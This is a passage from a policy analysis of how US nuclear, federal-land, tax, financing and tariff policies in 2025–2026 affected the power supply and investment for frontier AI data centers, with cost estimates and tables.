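| Unity, Deployable Energy | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory | 1 MW design |
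| Aalo-X test reactor, Aalo Atomics | July 4 | Idaho National Laboratory | Next reactor to make 10 MW of electricity in 2027 |

The count slightly overstates the pilot's results because Unity came through a different Department of Energy program, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). That leaves three reactors from the pilot. Only Ward 250 was outside a national laboratory. The result was still impressive for an industry that had built so little, and Aalo says it went from breaking ground to a sustained chain reaction in eight months.

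But all four reached criticality at zero power, meaning they ran a chain reaction with essentially no measurable energy output. Valar then began raising Ward 250's power. In *The Race to Criticality*, the newsletter writer genathekernel (2026) reports that the company used the reactor to run a single Nvidia chip on July 1.

Ward 250's initial test power would be enough to run only roughly 25 H100 chips. POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) gives that power as 100 kilowatts of heat. If the reactor turned a third of its heat into electricity, as Aalo's planned plant would, it would produce about 33 kilowatts. Newkirk and colleagues' model implies that each H100 needs 1.31 kilowatts.

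Aalo says its next reactor will supply 10 megawatts to a data center on the same site in 2027, according to a statement quoted in Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* (2026). That would power about 7,600 H100s and is 1% of the power of the 1-gigawatt site in the earlier example. Aalo then hopes to sell 50-megawatt plants to data centers, but it needs NRC approval first. Trump also ordered a faster review for designs that the Department of Energy has already tested, which could speed up that approval.

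### Restarts and contracts with existing plants

A closed plant already has a reactor, a turbine and usually much of its grid equipment, so restarting it should take less time than building a new one. KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* reports that the Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for three restarts.

| Plant | Megawatts | Federal loan or guarantee | Buyer | Power expected |
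|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 | Up to $1.52 billion | Two rural cooperatives | By March 2027 |
| Crane (Three Mile Island Unit 1), Pennsylvania | 835 | $1 billion | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 | About $1.9 billion | Google | 2029 |

(The Duane Arnold figure is what remains of the $4.4 billion after the other two.)

Palisades is the furthest along, but AI companies have no contract for its power. WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026) reports that the cooperatives will take all of it. The restart also began long before the orders. According to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New "Nuclear Golden Age"?*, the head of the Energy Department's loan office under President Biden proposed restarting the plant to Holtec, its buyer, in 2022. The department offered a conditional loan guarantee in March 2024.

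Holtec originally planned to generate power at Palisades in autumn 2025. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) attributes the delay to unexpected repairs, including work on about 1,400 cracked steam-generator tubes. The plant was old, and federal support didn't remove the need for these repairs. Shortly after fuel loading began in August 2026, a fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees, and Holtec and the NRC were still investigating the cause in October. Later that month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plant could restart by the end of November, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). But on November 30, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that Holtec had finished loading the fuel and still had to test the safety systems,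 heat the reactor up and start the chain reaction.

Crane matters more for AI because Microsoft has a 20-year contract for its power. Microsoft signed that contract eight months before the orders. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* reports that Constellation, the plant's owner, planned to spend $1.6 billion on the project. The federal loan came later, so it didn't start the project, though it fits the order's instruction to finance restarts.

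Regulators also helped Crane in 2026. FERC let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). In September the NRC finished its environmental review and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). The target is still to restart Crane before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026).

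Duane Arnold is the only one of the three plants whose contract with a technology company came after the orders. Google signed it in October 2025, but NextEra, the plant's owner, had taken a first licensing step in January, before the orders. The orders may have made the federal loan easier to get, but the plant won't supply power until 2029.

AI companies can also buy power from plants that never closed. In October 2026, Google and Constellation announced a 15-year agreement for 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants in PJM's region. That is more than all three restarts combined, but it adds no generation because the plants already serve the grid. Such a contract can secure a long-term supply for Google, but a new data center that needs a substation still has to wait for one to be built.

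### Fifteen years against two

The NRC's 18-month deadline could save a lot of time on new reactors, but licensing is often only a small part of the wait. For example, the developers of Vogtle 3, a large reactor in Georgia, applied for a license in March 2008, received it in February 2012 and began commercial operation in July 2023.

| Project | Licensing | License to power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
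| Vogtle 3, actual | 3.9 years | 11.5 years | 15.4 years |
| Vogtle 3 with an 18-month review | 1.5 years | 11.5 years | 13 years |
| Small reactor with an assumed three-year build | 1.5 years | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| Large data center, construction only | – | – | 1 to 2 years |

Vogtle was an unusually slow project, and later builders should be able to learn from it. Trump also told the NRC to set a high bar for requiring design changes during construction, which could prevent some delays. But even if a large reactor took six years to build instead of 11.5, the whole project would take 7.5 years, long enough for a company to build several data centers one after another.

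The small reactor would also come too late. If a developer had filed a complete application on the day Trump signed the orders, and the NRC had used its full 18 months, the license would have arrived on November 23, 2026. With a three-year build, the reactor would start operating in late 2029. Any help that reactors get from the December 2026 permitting law would come even later. Gas turbines, despite their long waiting lists, were a much more realistic source of new power in 2025 and 2026.

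### Could future power justify building now?

Supporters of the orders could reply that a company might open a data center on gas or grid power because it expects a reactor to take over later. In that case, the orders could have sped up data center construction in 2026 even if no new reactor was producing electricity yet.

This is possible, but the savings are probably too small to affect many decisions about AI chips. Grid power for the 1-gigawatt site in the earlier example costs about $0.5 billion a year, compared with $16 billion of computing. Even if the company expected nuclear power to halve its electricity bill, it would save only about 1.5% of the computing's value. Chips installed at the end of 2026 and used for five years would also be retired before a large reactor opened.

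Buildings last much longer than chips, so future power supply could have more influence on where companies build and how much room they leave for expansion. For instance, Valar and Nvidia announced a feasibility study for a 30-megawatt AI data center at the Utah reactor site. The pilot program plausibly led to this plan, since Valar built its test reactor under that program. But the study doesn't commit the companies to build, and 30 megawatts is tiny compared with what frontier training uses.

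The strongest evidence of a large investment linked to the orders is Google's other agreement with Constellation, announced the same day in October 2026. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* describes a $4.3 billion deal to add 890 megawatts by upgrading existing reactors. The companies say the deal advances UPRISE, a Department of Energy program that aims for 2.5 gigawatts of extra nuclear capacity by 2027 and 5 gigawatts by 2029.

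The companies also had reasons to make the deal without a federal program. They present it as a response to PJM's proposal that large customers bring their own power, and they say private money will pay for it. In January, two months before the department launched UPRISE, Meta had said it would support uprates at three plants owned by the power company Vistra. The uprates in Google's deal will also come too late for UPRISE's 2027 target. The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* reports that Constellation expects the first uprate by 2028 and Google expects all of them before the end of 2032.

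The department's offer to lend Vistra up to $4.2 billion is more clearly connected to the orders, because officials tied it to Trump's uprate goal. The loan would help add 433 megawatts at the same three plants that Meta had promised to support. But it is conditional, and the NRC's planning lists show Vistra applying for its main uprates between 2029 and 2032.

The orders most visibly affected reactor developers. Nuclear Newswire's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) says the race to criticality gave the companies involved "massive regulatory, financial, and technical tailwinds." Aalo is now expanding into a million-square-foot factory to mass-produce reactors for data centers. In June 2026, the Department of Energy announced financing for parts with long delivery times for ten large reactors. These investments could bring more power to AI in the 2030s, but they are not evidence that any company opened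 a data center sooner in 2025 or 2026.

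## Did federal land, national laboratories and the Genesis Mission add to frontier compute?

No data center on the federal land offered since 2025 is known to have supplied frontier computing capacity by the end of 2026. The Department of Energy had picked developers for two of the four sites it chose in July 2025, but both still had to settle their terms. The national laboratories were getting much bigger AI machines, but these were mainly for science and were smaller than the largest private site.

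### Four sites and two developers

Biden's January 2025 order told the Energy and Defense departments to find at least three sites each for private AI data centers. The Trump administration kept the idea. The Department of Energy sought proposals for 16 of its sites on April 3, 2025, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. On July 24, the day after Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, the department announced the four sites it had chosen, according to Mondaq.

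| Site | Developer | Planned size | Last reported state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1,800 MW | Chosen in July; lease unsigned in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1,000 MW | Chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department turning down proposals in August |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | Not announced | At least one proposal awaiting a decision in February |

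There is no sign that construction of a data center had begun at any of the four by the end of the year.

Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, has the most detailed plan. The energy company NextEra would build 2 gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the end of construction in 2031. POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* reports that the developers expect to finish in 2032 and to use just over 1.2 gigawatts of the power for computing.

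Brookfield had not announced who would use the site, and in July it was still talking to possible customers, according to WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The company estimated that 30% of the $100 billion budget would go to construction and the rest to chips and other equipment, so about $70 billion was for equipment with no publicly committed user.

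The developers say the old plant's transmission capacity, water supply and fiber-optic links will save a lot of time. That is plausible, because AI companies value a ready grid connection far more than cheap land. But the department took a year after choosing Paducah to choose Brookfield, while xAI needed only about nineteen months to bring Colossus 2 close to a gigawatt. Brookfield, which manages over $1 trillion of assets, could also have invested in a private site.

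Amentum would power the Savannah River data center with gas at first and nuclear energy later. According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, the company still needs a lease, permits, and safety and security reviews.

The Department of Energy asked for bids on two tracts at Oak Ridge in October 2025 and received some by the December deadline. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by late August 2026 the department was turning them down for now. A spokesman said it would concentrate on signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio. He gave no other reason, so the department may have lacked the staff to negotiate at every site at once.

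In a press release, the construction firm Clayco (2026) described its joint bid, led by the reactor company Deep Atomic, for a nuclear-powered data center in Idaho. The reactor would have had to come first. In December the department named Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee as possible hosts in a separate program for nuclear campuses, which may include data centers. Erblat and Merzbach (2026) reported in *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* that Idaho wasn't on the list, although its officials were still in contact with the department.

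Portsmouth wasn't among the original four sites, but its plan is by far the largest. A group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank wants to build a 10-gigawatt data center there, with 9.2 gigawatts of gas power. Japan would provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement with the United States. In March the local utility was still planning the transmission line's route, and the gas plants would face a long wait for turbines.

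### Army bases and Interior Department land

The Army moved a little faster than the Energy Department. In late March 2026, it conditionally chose two companies for exclusive talks, according to 李's *以土地换算力* (roughly, "trading land for computing power"). Carlyle would develop 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne would develop 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion. The companies would give the Army computing capacity instead of paying for the land.

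Fort Bliss was due to open in fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027) and Dugway in fiscal 2029. At Epoch AI's typical price of $30 billion per gigawatt, $2 billion would pay for a site of about 67 megawatts, including chips. If the $2 billion doesn't cover chips, the sites could be perhaps three times that size, which is still small compared with a frontier training site.

Free land doesn't save the companies much either. Even at a hypothetical price of $50,000 an acre, the Fort Bliss tract would cost $69 million, about 3% of the project's cost. The Army may also have concluded that power was scarcer than land. On November 19 it asked for proposals at nine more bases, giving priority to power plants and refusing any bid for a data center alone. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) describes this as a shift from the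 Army's earlier emphasis on data centers. The leases would last 25 years, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026), and bids aren't due until January 18, 2027.

The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases in October 2025 and later added three in Alaska. Most of these offers were still at the bidding or evaluation stage when 李 wrote.

Truthout's *There Are 0 Data Centers on Public Lands* reported in September 2026 that no data center had been built on land run by the Interior Department. The project that came closest was Townsite, near Boulder City, Nevada. The Bureau of Land Management approved a data center on a site it had previously approved for a solar project, without a new environmental assessment. An appeals board suspended the approval, and the bureau then withdrew it to reconsider, according to KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed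 on US public land tests oversight rules*.

Companies want to build data centers on federal land. CNA's *At least 17 data center campuses proposed on US public lands* cites a conservation group's count of 17 proposed campuses in six western states. The applications for these and related projects, such as roads and power lines, cover more than 24,000 acres.

### What the Genesis Mission builds

The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 directed the Energy Department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that design and carry out experiments.

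| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify available computing resources |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| July 22, 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
| August 21, 2026 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |

None of these tasks required the department to build a frontier data center.

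The July 2025 tax law had already given the department $150 million for science data and models. In December, it announced over $320 million of investments for the mission. At Epoch AI's price, $320 million would pay for about 11 megawatts of AI data center.

Individual grants are smaller still. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) describes the largest of nearly 300 awards, $60 million over three years for a project led by Idaho National Laboratory (unrelated to Meta's data center of the same name). The money is for using AI to speed up nuclear power, which might eventually help data centers. If the project spent all of it on renting H100s at $2.40 an hour, it could keep about 950 running for the three years.

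In December 2025, twenty-four organizations signed agreements to take part in the Genesis Mission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia and AMD. The agreements were statements of intent to work together and did not move the companies' training to government computers.

### The new machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy announced its largest AI systems in October 2025, a month before the Genesis order, so the order can't have caused them. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Nvidia and Oracle agreed to help build Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. Equinox was planned for the first half of 2026. At Oak Ridge, AMD and its partners planned a smaller system, Lux, for early 2026 and a larger one, Discovery, for delivery in 2028.

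The ownership is unusual because the department has normally bought its supercomputers. An Energy Department official told Reuters that the government would host the AMD systems, while the companies would supply the equipment and capital and share the computing power. The Argonne systems also rely on a public-private partnership with industry investment. Because companies may use part of this capacity for themselves, calling all of it "public" is a slight overstatement.

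Nvidia advertised 2,200 exaflops (2,200 × 10^18 operations per second) for the two Argonne systems together. This figure is for much less precise arithmetic than is usually used to compare training chips, and chips can do less precise arithmetic faster. Dividing it by the H100's 10^15 operations per second therefore gives 2.2 million H100-equivalents, which is about eight times too many. At the usual precision, one Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s.

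| System | Chips or power | H100-equivalents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, California | About 44,000 AMD chips | About 44,000 | In use since 2024 |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Blackwells | 25,000 | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Blackwells | 250,000 | Larger second system |
| Colossus 2, xAI | About 946 MW | 720,000 to 1.2 million | September 2026 |

The low estimate for Colossus 2 assumes it contains only H100s that need 1.31 kilowatts each, a figure implied by Newkirk and colleagues' model. The high estimate assumes Blackwells that need 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. Even if both Argonne systems were fully running by the end of 2026, they would have only 23% to 38% of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in September.

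### A shrinking public share

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's large AI machines. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The public machines kept growing, by about 1.9 times a year, but the leading private ones grew by about 2.7 times a year.

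The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of global AI supercomputer performance, and companies often keep their systems secret, so the true public share was probably lower. In early 2025, El Capitan had about 22% of the performance of xAI's first Colossus, the largest private system at the time. Solstice and Equinox might keep the public sector's best site about as far behind the private leader, but they wouldn't close the gap.

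At 2 kilowatts per chip, the Argonne systems would need roughly 220 megawatts. That is less than 1% of the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates all AI chips sold as of 2025 would need.

### Could they train a frontier model?

The Argonne systems would be big enough to train a very large model. If they ran together for 100 days at 40% of peak, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times as many as the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example. Nvidia has promoted the machines partly as a way for scientists to train large models for open science.

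But national laboratories usually divide their supercomputers among many projects in fields like climate, materials and fusion. A project that got 5% of those 100 days' computing would have less than 5 × 10^25 operations. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons. No company is known to have trained a leading general-purpose model on an Energy Department supercomputer. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its already trained reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for government scientists to use.

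The shared systems could still help companies a little, because a laboratory with spare power could give a company somewhere to run chips it can't use elsewhere. But if chips are scarcer than power, the public systems could slow frontier training slightly by using some of the chip supply.

### Help that doesn't show up as compute

The laboratories' main benefit may be their data and scientists rather than their chips. They have decades of experimental data that isn't on the public internet, and under the Genesis order the department is to work out how approved companies can use some of it. Their scientists can also find a model's mistakes in physics or chemistry, and a company could use those corrections to improve its next model without adding chips. Research contracts also bring in some revenue, but even the largest Genesis award is tiny compared with hyperscalers' spending.

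The department has given this kind of help before. In 2017 it gave six companies, including AMD and Nvidia, $258 million to develop technology for faster supercomputers. Some of what they learned probably improved the chips they later sold to AI companies. In February 2026 Oak Ridge set up an institute to study, among other things, how to cool data centers and reduce their energy use, and its results could also reach AI companies.

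This could well matter more than the land leases in the long run, but it works slowly. The department picked the nearly 300 Genesis projects only in July 2026. To have an effect by the end of the year, a project would have had to produce useful data or corrections, and a company would have had to train a model on them, all within five months.

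## Did tax cuts and official backing raise investment?

The July 2025 tax law probably raised spending on AI equipment, but not by much compared with what companies would have spent anyway. Published estimates, applied to the four hyperscalers' plans for 2026, imply $6 billion to $55 billion in extra equipment, and the lower half of that range is more likely. Official backing, such as the White House event for Stargate, brought data centers almost no new federal money. It may have encouraged investors, but its effect is very hard to measure.

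### What companies can deduct

Companies pay tax on their income minus their costs. They can deduct wages immediately, but they normally have to spread the cost of a long-lasting asset over several years, which is called depreciation. Bonus depreciation lets them deduct a share of that cost in the first year and the rest on the normal schedule. The 2017 tax law set the share at 100% and scheduled it to fall in stages, reaching 40% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. The 2025 law restored the full deduction for equipment acquired on or after January 20, 2025.

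The law also lets companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, as they could from 1954 until 2022, according to Amazon. In between, they had to spread the deduction over five years.

The law's full deduction for "qualified production property" almost certainly doesn't cover data-center buildings, because data centers sell computing. Under the IRS's *Interim Guidance on Special Depreciation Allowance for Qualified Production Property* (2026), a building qualifies only if its owner uses it to manufacture, produce or refine a physical product, and "production" covers only farming and chemicals. Space for research or software development doesn't count, and landlords generally can't claim the deduction for a tenant's work. Some commentators thought data-center buildings did benefit. TechInsights' *US Datacenter Investments Get a Big Beautiful Boost* (2025) credits the deduction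 with making data centers cheaper.

The mistake matters because deducting the whole cost at once would be worth far more for buildings than for servers. Companies typically write off commercial buildings over 39 years, according to EY's *Interim guidance clarifies 100% special depreciation allowance for qualified production property* (2026). At an 8% discount rate, the immediate deduction would be worth about 14% of a building's price, compared with under 2% for servers. A new chip factory could qualify, but only if construction began after January 19, 2025, so it would have had little time to produce chips for use in 2026.

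### What $10 billion of servers saves

Under the old law, a profitable company that paid the 21% federal rate and bought $10 billion of servers in 2025 would have deducted 40% of the cost at once and the other 60% on the normal schedule for computers. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) gives that schedule as 20%, 32%, 19.2%, 11.5%, 11.5% and 5.8% over six tax years. The company's first-year deduction would therefore have been 40% + 60% × 20% = 52% of the cost.

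| Tax year | Deduction, old law | Deduction, new law | Change in tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.20 | 10.00 | −1.01 |
| 2026 | 1.92 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 2027 | 1.15 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 2028 | 0.69 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 2029 | 0.69 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 2030 | 0.35 | 0 | +0.07 |

(Amounts in billions of dollars.)

The company pays $1.01 billion less in tax in the first year and $1.01 billion more over the next five. Amazon defends its low tax bill on these grounds, writing that the faster deduction "just changes the timing of our tax payments". But at an 8% discount rate, the later payments have a present value of $852 million, so the delay is worth about $156 million to the company, or 1.6% of the servers' price.

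For servers bought in 2026, when the old law would have allowed companies to deduct only 20% of the cost immediately, the first-year saving rises to $1.34 billion and the gain to $208 million.

A company that keeps buying equipment can also keep postponing tax. *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) compares the benefit to an interest-free loan from the government. If the company in the example bought $10 billion of servers every year, and the alternative were always the 40% rule, its postponed tax would level off at about $2.3 billion. It would owe that money only when it cut back its purchases.

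The research deduction is worth more per dollar. If the five-year rule allowed half a year's deduction in the first year, switching to an immediate deduction increases the deduction's value by about 3.6% of the cost, at the same discount rate. That makes AI researchers in the United States slightly cheaper to employ, which might help frontier development without adding any data centers.

### What the companies actually saved

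Federal tax bills at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell sharply in 2025 even though profits rose, according to the income tax notes in their annual reports.

| $ billion | Federal tax, 2024 | Federal tax, 2025 | US pretax profit, 2024 | US pretax profit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.8 | 61.9 | 89.5 |
| Alphabet | 19.9 | 13.7 | 108.1 | 143.6 |
| Meta | 9.6 | 2.8 | 66.3 | 79.6 |

(Amazon and Alphabet: cash paid. Meta: current tax expense.)

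If each company's tax had stayed at the same share of its US profit as in 2024, the three would have owed about $49 billion for 2025, rather than the $19 billion shown in the table. The $30 billion difference is about a tenth of their capex that year, but much of the reduction was unrelated to new equipment.

Wamhoff and Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank critical of the tax cuts, split the savings by cause. The three companies and Tesla reported $15.3 billion in savings from accelerated depreciation and $13.8 billion from catching up on research deductions they had been unable to take in earlier years. The catch-up deductions gave them cash but no reason to do more research, since they had already done the work. The depreciation figure includes deductions that the old law would have allowed.

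A larger figure often cited in this debate, $51 billion, comes from Gardner (2026), *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*. It is the gap between 21% of the same four companies' US profits and the tax they paid. That gap includes tax breaks for stock options and research that existed long before 2025, so it overstates the effect of the new law.

ITEP reports that Microsoft's current federal tax for its latest fiscal year was $2.46 billion on $101 billion of US profit. It attributes two-thirds of the company's tax breaks to accelerated depreciation.

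### How much more did they buy?

Companies can save a lot of tax on servers they would have bought anyway, so an estimate of the extra purchases can start with the fall in price. After counting the present value of its deductions, the company in the example pays $7.90 billion for its 2025 servers under the new law, 1.9% less than the $8.06 billion it would pay under the old one. For 2026 purchases, the price falls by 2.6%.

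Older research, which Zwick and Mahon summarize, suggests that investment rises by 0.5% to 1% when the cost of using equipment falls by 1%. Zwick and Mahon found much larger responses among more than 120,000 American firms during two earlier rounds of bonus depreciation. They compared industries that buy long-lived equipment, which gain most, with industries that buy short-lived equipment. Bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% in 2001–2004 and 16.9% in 2008–2010.

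Their 16.9% result can be scaled to give a high estimate of the 2025 law's effect. In their example of a computer purchase, the 50% deduction in force for most of 2008–2010 was worth about 2% of the price at the 35% tax rate of the time. At their 7% discount rate, the 2025 law's gain on servers bought in 2025 is about 72% as large. They also found that the largest firms responded about a fifth less than the investment-weighted average for all firms. Multiplying 16.9% by both factors gives about 10%.

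| | 2025 purchases | 2026 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in after-tax price | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Extra equipment, older research | 1% to 2% | 1.3% to 2.6% |
| Extra equipment, scaled from Zwick and Mahon | 10% | 13% |

The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that goes to equipment, all of it in the United States, the older research implies that $6 billion to $12 billion is due to the tax law. The high estimate implies about $55 billion. At $20 billion of equipment per gigawatt, these amounts would equip 0.3 to 2.8 gigawatts of data centers, provided the companies could get the chips and power.

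There are good reasons to doubt the high estimate. Servers are short-lived equipment, so a company that mainly buys them resembles Zwick and Mahon's comparison group more than the firms that responded strongly. The method also compares firms, so it can't show whether higher demand raises equipment prices for everyone. If chips or memory are scarce, some of the tax saving goes to suppliers through higher prices instead of adding computing capacity.

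The law also had less time to affect investment in 2025 than its start date suggests. It covered equipment acquired from January 20, but Trump didn't sign it until July 4. A company could have bought more before July because it expected the law to pass, but otherwise the deduction for those months rewarded purchases it had already made.

Companies short of cash have more reason to respond to the tax cut. Borrowing is expensive for them, so they care more about the $1 billion they get now than about the $156 million present-value gain. If such a company discounts future money at 20%, the gain on $10 billion of servers doubles to about $320 million. Zwick and Mahon found that small firms responded 95% more than big ones, and that firms with little cash or no dividends responded 1.5 to 2.6 times as much as others.

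Hyperscalers had less spare cash by 2026 than they used to. Amazon (2026) reported $161.4 billion of cash from operations for the twelve months to June, well below the $220 billion it plans to spend this year. It can still borrow easily, but a tax cut that delivers billions in cash probably mattered more to it in 2026 than it would have two years earlier.

The AI developers with the least cash often can't use the deduction right away, because they are making losses and owe no federal income tax. They can save the deduction for later years, but Zwick and Mahon found that firms responded only when the benefit was immediate. They could gain indirectly by renting servers from a profitable company that passes on part of its tax saving.

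Meta may already have had more deductions than it could use. It ended 2025 with $16.35 billion of unused federal losses and expects to owe the corporate alternative minimum tax, which is 15% of profits as reported to shareholders, with some adjustments. Wamhoff and Gardner note that this tax allows accelerated depreciation, so an extra server would still cut Meta's tax, but perhaps by 15 cents per dollar deducted instead of 21. Meta booked a $15.93 billion charge when the law passed, mostly because of the minimum tax, and reversed $8.03 billion of it after the Treasury eased the treatment of past research costs (Meta, 2026). These accounting entries did not make new servers cheaper.

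### Stargate, Intel and new money

Stargate used no federal money, and construction in Texas had already begun when Trump hosted the announcement at the White House, so at least part of the announcement described an existing plan. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) puts the full plan at up to 20 data centers. The promised $500 billion was a target, and the partners still had to raise most of it.

The event could still have helped them raise it, because a lender might reasonably expect a project the president has praised to have less trouble with federal agencies. Trump continued his support, promising in July 2025 to "use every tool at our disposal" to build AI infrastructure. But the companies were well known and their products were growing fast, so it is hard to say which lenders would have refused without his support.

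The government's largest early stake in a chip company included little new money. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. Chen explains that it converted money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. The deal may have made Intel more secure, but Intel made few of the chips used to train frontier models, and any new factory the deal paid for would take years to build.

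In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make companies expect fewer rules, which might encourage some investment in AI products. The order probably didn't change many decisions about data centers, because complying with state rules on AI models costs little compared with building a gigawatt of capacity.

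### The argument over guarantees

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the White House science office to support, among other things, extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. It argued that this would "lower the effective cost of capital" and attract private money. Congress had just raised the credit to 35%. At that rate, a credit covering the full cost of a $10 billion data center would be worth $3.5 billion, more than twenty times the gain from deducting $10 billion of servers early.

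In early November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government could backstop the financing of AI chips. With a federal guarantee, taxpayers would repay lenders if the borrower couldn't, so lenders would accept lower interest. A guarantee that cut the rate on $10 billion of debt by four percentage points would save the borrower $400 million a year. Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, then ruled out a federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

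The hyperscalers kept raising their investment plans after that refusal. By early February 2026 the plans totaled more than $640 billion for the year, so the companies evidently weren't counting on a guarantee. This is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which depends far more on outside investors.

The administration was more willing to offer loans and guarantees for American AI projects abroad. In July 2025 it ordered officials to use the Export-Import Bank and other agencies for this purpose, but Chen could find few details of the program six months later.

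### Less risk or more demand?

Chen, who works at the research institute Data & Society, argues that the government is "derisking" AI by using tax breaks, land, easier permits and financial support to make private investment safer. He also counts the tariff exemption for computer equipment, though that mostly spared companies a cost the same administration was imposing on other imports. In his view, the public takes on more of the risk without sharing the rewards.

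He writes that there was no shortage of private capital and that the policy sustains investment by making returns more certain, but he doesn't claim that it created the boom. His position is quite close to the view that demand drove the spending. Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud sales grew 28% in the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft (2026) reported 27% growth in cloud revenue for the April–June quarter. Wamhoff and Gardner, who are critical of the tax cuts, think the deduction most likely rewarded companies for investments they would have made anyway.

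The two views differ more about what would happen if demand fell short of expectations. Sales grew so fast in 2025 and 2026 that companies had little need of a government safety net, so we can't tell from those years how much one is worth. In a slump, though, a government that had called AI vital to national security might find it hard to let a large developer fail. Lenders who expect a rescue would lend more today, even if officials rule one out. Sacks's refusal of a bailout should have made them less confident, but he gave it when no company needed one, so it is weak evidence of what the government would do in a slump.

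## Which US policies slowed frontier AI?

Tariffs probably slowed frontier AI more than any other federal policy through 2026, but they added only perhaps 3% to 6% to the cost of a large data center because the government exempted most chips and servers. Visa fees, cuts to research funding, and limits on wind and solar power will mostly matter later. The war with Iran did more harm to data centers in the Persian Gulf than to those in the United States.

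### What the tariffs cover

The legal basis for the most important tariffs is Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump raised the tariff on steel and aluminum to 50% in June 2025 and applied the same rate to many copper products in August.

In April 2026 he also changed the duty on products that merely contain steel or aluminum. Importers had paid duty only on the value of the metal. Under the White House's *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, they pay it on the product's full value, usually at a lower rate. For a $1 million machine containing $300,000 of steel, the old duty would have been 50% of the steel's value, or $150,000. If the machine falls in the new 25% group, the duty is $250,000.

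| Import | Duty since April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Steel, aluminum and most copper articles | 50% |
| Many products made largely of these metals | 25% |
| Some grid and heavy industrial equipment | 15% through 2027 |
| Some advanced AI chips | 25%, with an exemption for US data centers |

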